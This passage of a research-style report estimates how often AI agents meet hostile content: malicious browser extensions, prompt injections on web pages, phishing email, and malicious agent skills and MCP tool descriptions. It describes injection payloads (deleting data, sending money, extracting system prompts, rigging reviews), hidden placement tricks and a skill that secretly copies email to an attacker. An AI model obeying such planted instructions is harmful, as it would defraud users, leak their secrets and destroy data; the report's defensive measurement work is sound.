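Two more cases followed in the summer of 2026. Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had 1.6 million downloads, after researchers found a hidden component that could record which sites users visit. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) says the recording was off by default, so it is unclear how many users lost data. In August, Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026) reported a campaign to steal cryptocurrency and passwords. The campaign reached 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly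 weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026).

An attacker can also get a badge without buying or building up a trusted extension. The Hacker News (2026) describes two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar with about a million users and copied people's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. Together they had over 900,000 downloads, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), and the one with 600,000 had a "Featured" badge.

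None of these reports counts the updates and sales that did no harm, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a trusted extension will turn hostile. They also don't rule out that extensions with a "Featured" badge are safer than average.

### Why counts of blocked apps are a poor guide

Google says it blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from Google Play in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns.

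Most of these rejections may have little to do with malware. Apple's total includes 443,000 for privacy violations and 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users, but only 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. The total also counts submissions, so an app rejected twice may be counted twice.

A larger problem is that users meet only the apps that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the bad apps and block *B* of them, the number they miss is

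*B* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If all 1.75 million apps that Google blocked were harmful, a review process that caught 99.9% of harmful apps would have let about 1,750 through, while one that caught 90% would have let about 194,000 through. The number of blocked apps therefore doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. Users' risk would also depend on how often people downloaded those apps.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Google rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts in 2024, according to TechSpot, and both figures fell sharply in 2025. Google says its defences discouraged attackers, but the figures would also have fallen if attackers had become better at getting past review. Apple's rejections barely changed from the nearly 2 million it reported for 2024 in *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

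Removals after approval are more informative. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary apps, such as puzzles or calculators, and then changed to commit fraud. That is more than twice the number of submissions it rejected for hidden features. Apple doesn't report how many times these apps were downloaded or how long they were available, so even this figure doesn't give a risk per install.

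Google also found 27 million new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025, but it gives no comparable number for apps inside the store. Google's best figure for how often users encounter harmful apps is still the old one mentioned earlier, 0.04% of Play downloads.

### How Google Play can be the main source of unwanted apps and still be relatively safe

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used logs from 12 million Android devices running one company's security software between June and September 2019. The logs often recorded which program had installed each app. The study counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. This category is broader than hostile apps, since about 60% of the flagged files were nuisances such as aggressive adware. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, and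 11.2% encountered malware.

The table shows the main routes by which apps arrived. Each route's risk per install is its share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs, compared with the same ratio for Google Play.

| Route | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Risk per install (Play = 1) | Share of distinct files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 1 | 0.6% |
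| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 3.2% |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.1 | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 19 | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 19 | 1.2% |

Google Play supplied two-thirds of the unwanted installs because it supplied nearly seven-eighths of all installs. If 1,000 of every 100,000 installs were unwanted, they would include 675 of Play's 87,200 installs (0.8%) and 104 of the 5,700 from other stores (1.8%).

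Kotzias and colleagues describe other stores as five times riskier than Play, based on the share of distinct files that were flagged. The gap is less than half as large when measured per install. Unwanted apps that got into Play seem to have been relatively popular there, so counting files understates how often users installed them. Web downloads had the highest share of flagged files, 3.8%, but made up less than 0.1% of installs.

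Rates also varied by store. Antivirus engines flagged 0.7% of files from Amazon's store and 11.7% from Huawei's. The researchers credit Play's vetting for its low rate, and they are probably right, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Play may attract different developers and users, and some people who install files by hand want apps that antivirus engines flag.

### What an agent can infer from approval, age and popularity

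A store's approval is a reason to assume less risk than for a file from an unknown website, but how much less depends on the store. For Google Play, a reasonable starting estimate is that a few in 10,000 downloads are harmful, though that figure is old. For Chrome extensions, it is safer to assume that just under 1% of installs are harmful until Google publishes a more precise number.

As with packages, these estimates are too low if a web page told the agent to install the extension or app. Google advises people to be careful of sites that try to rush them into installing an extension, especially one that has little to do with the site. An agent should first check whether the user's task needs the extension.

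Age is weaker evidence of safety for extensions than for packages. Waiting a week before installing keeps out most hijacked npm releases, but it would help much less in a store where malware lasts 380 days on average. ShadyPanda's extensions were harmless for years before a hostile update, which then went undetected for over a year. A short wait would have helped with QuickLens, which was gone from the store within weeks of its hostile update.

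Popularity is no better as a sign of safety. In the data from Hsu and colleagues, malicious extensions averaged 27,000 users, against 11,000 for those with no known problem. A quarter of the malicious ones had more than 5,000 users, while a quarter of the others had more than 220. Some of this difference may exist because small malicious extensions get less scrutiny and go unnoticed. But an agent still shouldn't treat a few thousand users as evidence that an extension is safe. A large audience also makes an extension more valuable to a dishonest buyer.

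Ratings hardly help identify malware either. Among rated extensions, the median was 5 out of 5 for those with no known problem and 4.997 for malware.

An extension's permissions and its publisher's record are more useful warning signs. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser permissions, compared with one for extensions with no known problem. Developers with one malicious extension had published nearly five on average. Attackers can adapt to both checks, for example by opening new accounts. Many malicious extensions requested access to a long list of Google addresses instead of every site, which Hsu and colleagues suspect was meant to avoid a closer review.

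Since an approved extension can change at any time, checking it once at installation isn't enough. The simplest precaution is for the operator to give the agent a separate browser profile with only the extensions the task requires. If an extension changes owner or requests new permissions, the operator should disable it until someone has checked the new version.

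## How often do web pages and emails carry hostile content or instructions aimed at AI?

Instructions meant to redirect an AI are rare on the open web. In the best count, they appeared on about one page in 124,000. However, no store reviews web pages before an agent reads them, and an agent can read hundreds in a day. Malicious email is far more common, at roughly one message in 18 before filtering, but the available counts don't show how much of it targets AI rather than people.

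An agent's operator can use the web figure to estimate how often the agent will encounter such an instruction, but not to decide how it should respond. Once an agent finds an instruction to drop its task, the millions of harmless pages are irrelevant to that decision. Between 1% and 68% of these instructions are hostile, depending on the definition, and very few would help the user.

### How rare injections are on the open web

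Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 injections, which were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched and 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. That is one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter a page with an injection about once every four months.

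A few site owners strongly influence the page rate. The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates account for 95% of these injections. Five of the ten most common templates each appear on only one or two hosts, but together they cover up to 3,368 of the pages (29%). If those owners removed the text, the page rate could fall sharply with little change in the host rate.

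Injections are less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. Agents don't visit pages at random, so an agent that sticks to well-known sites probably encounters fewer injections than the crawl suggests. But job boards, shopping sites, web hosts and phone companies have elevated rates even at some of the higher ranks.

Attackers can also make agents more likely to find their pages by pushing them up the search results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that did this, both documented by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. An agent that searches for an obscure tool's documentation may therefore be more likely to encounter hostile content than the average rate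 across web pages suggests, though these cases don't show how much more likely.

### What the injections ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from AI | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
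| Promote a product, person or page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to 20,249 because an injection can have more than one purpose. One site, for instance, tells AI systems to return random numbers and then warns them against training on its content.

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to produce junk, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. They are aimed mainly at programs that collect text in bulk for AI. An agent that obeyed one would spoil its user's task, but the site's owner would gain little from disrupting that user. The disruptive group also includes 157 command injections, with orders to delete a database or every file on a computer.

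Promotional injections are more clearly exploitative. They tell the AI to write only a positive review, to cite a page as the authoritative source, or to give one job applicant full marks and mark down the others. Attempts at data theft are very rare. Of the 13 attempts, nine ask only for the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four ask for secrets such as access keys. Some may not be serious, since one asks the AI to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

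### Rare among pages, common among instructions to AI

The same data give very different rates depending on whether the denominator is pages or injections.

| What counts as hostile | Injections (at most) | Share of injections | Share of crawled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection and data theft | 170 | 1.1% | 1 in 8 million |
| The above and promotion | 1,691 | 11% | 1 in 850,000 |
| The above and all other disruption | 10,428 | 68% | 1 in 140,000 |

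These figures are upper limits for the injections the researchers found, because adding the categories counts some injections twice. The page shares are also slightly too high because they include pages that came only from Censys or Shodan.

The overlap matters most in the last row, where many of the disruptive injections may also be attempts to protect content. At most 9,821 injections are labeled as protective, meant to detect AI, or unclear. That leaves at least 5,566, or 36%, that are purely disruptive, promotional or meant to steal data.

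The middle row comes closest to the definition of hostile as made to harm or exploit whoever uses the item, because it leaves out the junk requests, which are mostly a nuisance for scrapers. One host supplied about a third of the promotional injections, and without it the 11% would fall to about 8%. Counting hosts instead of injections also gives about 8%. So roughly one in ten of these instructions is hostile, while one in 850,000 pages carries a hostile instruction. The rates differ by a factor of more than 90,000 because the first is a share of instructions and the second is a share of pages.

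An operator can use the page rate to decide whether to let an agent browse, or how much to spend on monitoring it. An agent that has just found an injection has more reason to ignore the text than the one-in-ten share suggests, because the other nine in ten aren't there to help the user either. A site's request that AI companies not train on its content may deserve respect, but an agent can take it into account without stopping its task.

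These shares don't apply to all instructions addressed to AI, because the researchers searched for phrases based on known attack patterns, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or take on a new role. The search would usually have missed a polite note to AI readers. This method also helps explain why 99% of the injections try to replace the AI's task.

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl that searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI" and common phrases for overriding an AI's instructions. Google's model Gemini classified the matches, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI away, a small number of malicious cases, and what it calls helpful guidance, in which site owners ask AI systems to add relevant context when they summarise a page. Google considers this guidance benign, but notes that the same kind of instruction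 could easily add misinformation or send users elsewhere.

Another example is a report on prompt injection by Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team. It opens with a directive for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. An agent that followed this directive would be safer. Text is therefore suspicious when it tries to replace the user's task, not merely because it addresses an AI.

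An agent also has to distinguish real injections from text that quotes them. Google, like Khodayari and colleagues, found that most matches in a simple search were harmless, and that many were in articles about prompt injection. An agent that abandoned every page containing "ignore previous instructions" would therefore mostly abandon harmless pages, including many articles on AI security.

### Who writes injections and where they put them

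In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the injections themselves. Material that outsiders posted on a platform, such as job adverts, accounted for 18%, and comments and other user posts for 2%. The share from user posts rises to 28% (81 of 285) when counted by host instead of by injection. An agent with good reason to trust a site's owner may therefore still encounter a stranger's instructions in the comments.

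About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical details that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 were in the body of the page, and Khodayari and colleagues opened those pages in a browser in January 2026 to check which injections a human visitor would see. Only 236 were visible. Site owners had hidden 2,703, for example by matching the text colour to the background or covering the text, and most of the rest had disappeared since the crawl.

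Which injections an agent sees therefore depends on how it loads pages. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss nearly all of these injections, though it could still encounter instructions inside images, which the study didn't look for. An agent that reads the source code would see the hidden text, and also the headers if its software passed them on.

Hidden instructions to an AI are suspicious because a person checking the page would not notice them, but they aren't always hostile, since protective injections are often hidden too. Hostile injections can also be visible. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections in its own data used visible text, sometimes in a page's footer, where few people look.

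Injections also last much longer than hostile npm packages, which usually disappear within hours. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the 9,676 pages. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at a year. Most of the text belongs to the site's owner, so nobody else is likely to remove it. A waiting period like the one for new packages would do little good, because an old page is not much safer than a new one.

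### Signs of growth and more serious attacks

The October 2025 crawl is more than a year old, and the number of injections has probably risen since then. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no absolute numbers, so the increase could come from a small number of pages. If all injections had grown at that pace from October 2025 until December 2026, they would still be rare, appearing on about one page in 34,000.

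The malicious cases Google found were not very sophisticated. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

Unit 42's March 2026 report describes more determined attackers. Its main case is a scam page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, including text in several languages and instructions that a script assembled after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-checking system.

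Several of the other twelve cases it describes in detail involve money. One page contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to sign the user up for a paid subscription. A site impersonating a betting company included instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Two more cases involved instructions to delete data, and one of these also included a command designed to crash the computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers a similar collection by the security company Forcepoint, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys.

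Unit 42 found a much more harmful mix of injections than the crawl did. It classed 14.2% of injections as attempts to destroy data and another 9.5% as attempts to get past AI moderators. In contrast, command injections of every kind made up 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. This is most likely because the two groups looked in different places. Unit 42 used data from its company's security products, which probably see more malicious sites than a general crawl does, and it doesn't report the number of injections or pages it examined. It also graded severity by what an attacker wanted, so a joke about deleting a database counts as critical. Its cases are good evidence that some people now write injections for profit, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

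### Phishing sites

An agent with access to a user's accounts can also fall for ordinary phishing, in which a fake site or message tricks the victim into giving up passwords or money. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 1,069,681 phishing sites reported between April and June, 10% more than in the previous quarter. APWG, an industry association, counts a site once even if attackers send out thousands of different links to it.

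The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 1,129,248 domain names reported for phishing between May and July 2026. Attackers registered 81% of them for phishing. The remaining 215,000 or so presumably include many legitimate sites that attackers broke into or misused, so a domain's good record doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

By comparison, Khodayari and colleagues found injections of any kind on 2,042 hosts. The crawl covers only part of the internet, while phishing reports cover all of it, but that can't be the main reason for a gap of more than 500 to one. For now, a hostile website is much more likely to target people than AI agents.

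Phishing also seems to be growing faster than before. The Cybercrime Information Center recorded 4.25 million attacks in the year to April 2026, up from 1.96 million the year before. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, as the number of reports it collected nearly doubled.

Neither organisation gives a total from which to calculate a rate. If the world had 400 million registered domain names, about one in 350 would have been reported for phishing in those three months. The share of page visits that end on a phishing site should be far lower, because many of these sites get their visitors from messages, not ordinary browsing. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't apply the web's average to a link in an email. Neither source gives a rate for pages that spread malware.

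### Malicious email

Email has better statistics because filtering companies also see harmless messages. Cloudflare, which filters email for businesses, classed 5.6% of the messages it analysed in 2025 as malicious. The share was between 4% and 6% for most of the year and jumped in October, probably because Cloudflare had improved its classifier.

Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) gives a much higher figure, one in three of 3.1 billion emails in January 2026, but this includes unwanted spam. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June, but not how many emails Microsoft scanned. Cloudflare's 5.6% is therefore the most useful starting point, although its customers may not be typical.

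Most agents read email that has already been filtered, so the share of malicious messages they see depends mainly on the filter. If it stops 99% of malicious messages and lets all the harmless ones through, about one delivered message in 1,700 is malicious. If it stops only 90%, the figure is about one in 170. An agent that handles 100 emails a day would see a malicious one every two or three weeks in the first case and every other day in the second.

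The messages that get through may not look hostile. In business email compromise, a common fraud, the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier. Microsoft found that in around 90% of these frauds, the attacker opens with a vague message such as "Are you at your desk?" and makes the request only after someone replies. APWG also reports a rise in phishing that begins with an ordinary business enquiry and sends the link later. An agent that answers routine mail automatically could send the reply the attacker needs, and a filter that judges each message separately would have little evidence of fraud in the opening message.

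One email campaign on 1 June 2026 reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some messages asked for a list of unpaid invoices with customers' contact details. Others impersonated the chief executive and asked staff to redirect a salary payment. The emails contained no malicious links or attachments, and they passed the standard technical checks on the sending domain. Those checks confirm which domain a message came from but don't verify the identity of the named sender. An agent with access to the accounts or payroll system should therefore confirm such a request through another channel, even when the email passes every check.

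Calendar invitations need similar care. They made up about 4% of the malicious attachments and links that Microsoft detected, but the number detected nearly quadrupled in June. An invitation can put a harmful link in a user's calendar before anyone opens the email, and an agent that later reads the calendar might think the user created the entry.

None of these companies reports what share of emails contain instructions written for an AI. The 5.6% is not a good estimate of that share, which could be thousands of times smaller.

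### Social media and private documents

Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling. Google is saving social media for a separate study. In APWG's report, the security company ZeroFox found that threats on Reddit nearly quadrupled between the first and second quarters of 2026 and that malicious advertisements on Meta's platforms rose almost sevenfold. But the report gives these growth rates without the underlying counts, and they cover scams and impersonation rather than prompt injection.

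The best data on posts come from Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write all the posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts from the site's first eleven weeks, of which 9,247, or one in 283, matched at least one of 11 patterns typical of prompt injection. That is some 200 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, where about one page in 59,000 matched before review. However, the two studies used different patterns, and nobody checked the Moltbook matches by hand. Some of the Moltbook patterns are fragments of ordinary programming commands, which agents might share for good reasons.

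Moltbook also allows a rough estimate of the share of all instructions that are injections, which web crawls can't provide. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and found language that urged the reader to act in 18.4% of them. If that share holds for the larger collection, and every injection is also an instruction of this kind, about 2% of the posts with instructions match an injection pattern. The true hostile share could be lower, because many matches may be harmless, or higher, because a scam can work without matching any of the 11 patterns. A network of agents is also a poor model for README files or help pages. Still, the 2% estimate is more useful to an agent than any rate per page, because it counts only posts that contain instructions.

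Private documents are even harder to study because outsiders can't crawl them, but research papers provide some evidence. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who were improperly using AI. The study rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors' own papers. The search used only a few phrases, and authors could have removed the text before posting their papers, so 18 is a minimum.

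These authors stood to gain from an AI's verdict, as did the job applicants and the advertiser in the web data. An agent that screens applications, reviews papers or approves advertisements should therefore expect injections much more often than on one page in 124,000. The actual rate for such agents is unknown, as is the number of websites that show injections only to agents.

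## How often are the skills and tool servers made for agents malicious?

People install skills so that an agent will follow them, whereas an agent isn't supposed to obey a web page. In the 2026 scans with hand-checked findings, roughly one in 400 to one in 1,200 published skills were malicious. On ClawHub, bulk uploads pushed the share above 10% for a few weeks. A census of the public registry of MCP servers found no openly hostile tool descriptions, but it did find serious weaknesses in about one server in 13. Two in five servers with several versions had changed without any obvious sign.

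### How a skill or tool description reaches the model

A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md text file and sometimes a few scripts. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the agent at first sees only each skill's name, location and short description. If the description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full text and works from it. Any scripts run with the user's permissions.

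An MCP server usually sends the agent text before the agent has chosen a tool. This text lists the server's tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) says the model reads these descriptions as trusted context before it decides what to send to a tool. In what researchers call tool poisoning, a hostile description could include an instruction to read a password file first, even if the server's code is clean.

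*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that worked similarly. The skill offered help with email and told the agent to send a blind copy of every message to an attacker, without asking the user or mentioning it. These instructions were in plain English, so an antivirus program would have found no malicious code. Of the 632 harmful elements the researchers identified in malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code.

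Many defences against prompt injection try to separate the user's instructions from outside text. Etteib and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a skill, because the user wants the agent to follow the outside text. A hostile line in a skill is one command among many legitimate ones.

### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

The email skill was one of 98,380 that Liu and colleagues collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills hosted on GitHub. Automated checks for 14 suspicious patterns, which included having a language model read the instructions, flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys as bait. In 762 cases they saw suspicious behavior, such as the bait being sent to an outside server. Two researchers independently reviewed those cases and confirmed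 157 skills as malicious, about one in 630 of those collected. The sites later removed or delisted all 157.

Among the 157 found to be malicious, 110 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere, often while collecting passwords and access keys. Another 16 mainly tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. One publisher made 85 of the 157, each posing as a different brand's tool. Without that publisher, the rate would have been about one in 1,370.

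The researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. That implies about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the rate to one in 420. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If the same share of all unconfirmed candidates hid attacks, about 4% of all the skills would be malicious. This is unlikely, because many ordinary scripts contain code that runs only under certain conditions, but the true rate remains very uncertain. The researchers did not run the test on the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

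### Why the first reports on ClawHub were so much higher

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands and use its owner's accounts. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. The report dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills in one day.

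Several companies examined the marketplace over the following days and reported very different shares of malicious skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) put the share at around 17%. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, by which time a large cleanup had left 3,498 skills. If the cleanup had removed nearly all the malicious packages, they had made up about a quarter of everything published. But *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the security company Snyk, confirmed only 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%.

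Bulk uploads explain most of the difference in malicious rates between ClawHub and the sites that Liu and colleagues searched. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign. Of the remaining 2,522 skills, six (0.24%) were malicious, which is close to the rate elsewhere. Two accounts published 90% of the 1,184 packages that Antiy found. Liu and colleagues also searched in January and did not include ClawHub, so they would have missed these uploads.

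The campaign's skills were named like cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools or automatic updaters. Their documentation included instructions for the user or agent to first install a helper program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. *MalSkillBench* later gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them used this kind of fake prerequisite. An agent that didn't treat a skill's setup instructions as sufficient reason to install an unfamiliar program would have avoided most of these attacks.

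The 1.9% figure is low mainly because the Snyk team did not have time to review every skill its detectors had flagged. The detectors found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, which could include all 341 of Koi's. The 13.4% isn't the malicious share either, since a critical issue can be just a download from an unknown site.

Some of the remaining differences may come from how the companies counted. Bitdefender linked one account to 199 malicious skills, while Antiy attributed 390 packages to the same account. Antiy may have counted several versions of a skill separately or found more uploads.

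Another widely repeated figure seems to be wrong. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for the claim that the campaign planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Koi had raised its count to 824 by 16 February, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the share was under 8%. To get 20%, you have to divide the 16 February count by the size of the registry about two weeks earlier.

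### Rates after the first wave

Later scans found much lower rates, even on ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) searched 150,108 skills in seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious. In June, Etteib and colleagues reported scanning 134,934 skills in three marketplaces and confirming 131 as malicious.

| Scan | Where and when in 2026 | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
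| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, 16 February | 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, by March | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | ClawHub, by June | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, by June | 102,194 | 83 | 0.08% |

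Etteib and colleagues found no malicious skills on the third marketplace, Skills.sh, but they checked only 2,512 skills there. Their other figures are probably too low, because their detector caught only about half of the planted attacks in a laboratory test. They also left out 121 flagged skills on which the reviewers disagreed, and 80 hacking tools that were not aimed at the person installing them.

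Excluding hacking tools lowers the measured rate. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in July and August and rated 5.4% as malicious or suspicious. Hacking tools made up about a third of these. The rest of the gap doesn't show that skills had become far more dangerous since June, because the verdicts came from language models and the human review that would measure their precision was unfinished. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same in only 84% of cases. They also left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and they warn against treating their figures as rates for a whole marketplace.

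A reasonable starting estimate is that a skill picked at random from a large marketplace has a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of being malicious, perhaps doubled to allow for missed attacks. During a bulk campaign, the true rate can be 50 or more times that estimate. An agent can't reliably tell when a campaign is under way, so it should be more suspicious of a skill that appeared in the last few days than of one that has been listed for months.

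Nobody has published a good rate per download. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account that were still available and had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each, not far from the average of 180 for malicious PyPI packages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and they saw malicious skills with significant numbers of downloads. In the scan by Pandey and colleagues, the share of skills with signs of a threat fell from 4.6% in ClawHub's least downloaded group to 2.0% in the most downloaded. On skillsmp.com, which shows GitHub stars instead of downloads, there was no trend by number of stars.

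### How scanners disagree about the same skills

A user who can't review a skill may rely on a security scanner, but different scanners flag very different sets of skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May 2026. The first, VirusTotal, runs files through about 70 antivirus and reputation services. The second searches for risky patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks what a skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do.

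ClawHub combines their results with other information, such as a skill's origin, and a language model gives the final verdict. The verdict was malicious for 206 skills (0.3%) and suspicious for 25,504 (37.8%).

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 72.8% | 12.7% |
| Code and text patterns | 6.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
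| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% | 75.3% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8% of the ClawHub skills, but all three agreed on only 0.69%. Someone could use the same data to report that half of ClawHub is risky or that hardly any of it is. In 81.9% of the flagged cases, only one scanner had flagged the skill. VirusTotal and SkillSpector agreed on 3,286 skills, not many more than the roughly 2,550 expected if they had flagged skills independently.

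The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. For example, SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. ClawHub rated the skill clean because it works as described, although it needs sensitive access. A SkillSpector flag makes a "malicious" verdict less likely, since the scanner flags nearly half of all skills but only 7% of the malicious ones. A VirusTotal flag raises the chance of that verdict from 0.3% to 2.9%. Even this may overstate how well the flag predicts malicious skills, because VirusTotal's result is used in reaching the verdict.

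The verdicts are also imperfect. One skill labeled malicious openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which may be a good reason to ban it but isn't an attack on the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues say their data shouldn't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are.

A clean scan is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. Fifty of the 206 malicious skills passed all three scanners. When Etteib and colleagues tested 65 skills they had confirmed as malicious, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. Their own detector caught 62, but they had found the skills with that detector or a variant of it, so the comparison favours it. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to screen for them.

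### What the census of MCP servers found

Kraishan looked mainly for weaknesses in his census of MCP servers. In August 2026, he collected all 21,643 servers in the public registry and scanned the 14,353 whose code he could get. He also searched tool descriptions for hidden instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or conceal an action from the user, and found none.

The scan found no overt tool poisoning among 14,353 servers, which gives an upper bound of 0.027%, or about one in 3,700. At any higher rate, it would very probably have found at least one case. However, the scanner could extract tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those raises the upper bound to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The scan also searched for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It shows that the kind of poisoning in published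 demonstrations is rare in the registry, but it doesn't measure how common hostile servers are in general.

Serious weaknesses were much more common. The scanner reported them in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication, often because the developer had left a setting too open.

Padilla found similar problems in July 2026 when he tested 414 servers that were live on the internet. He found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to control access, and he identified 68 flaws serious enough to report. If an outsider exploited a flaw in one of these servers, an agent using it could still receive hostile text or corrupted data. But the 7.6% is a rate of vulnerable servers, not hostile ones.

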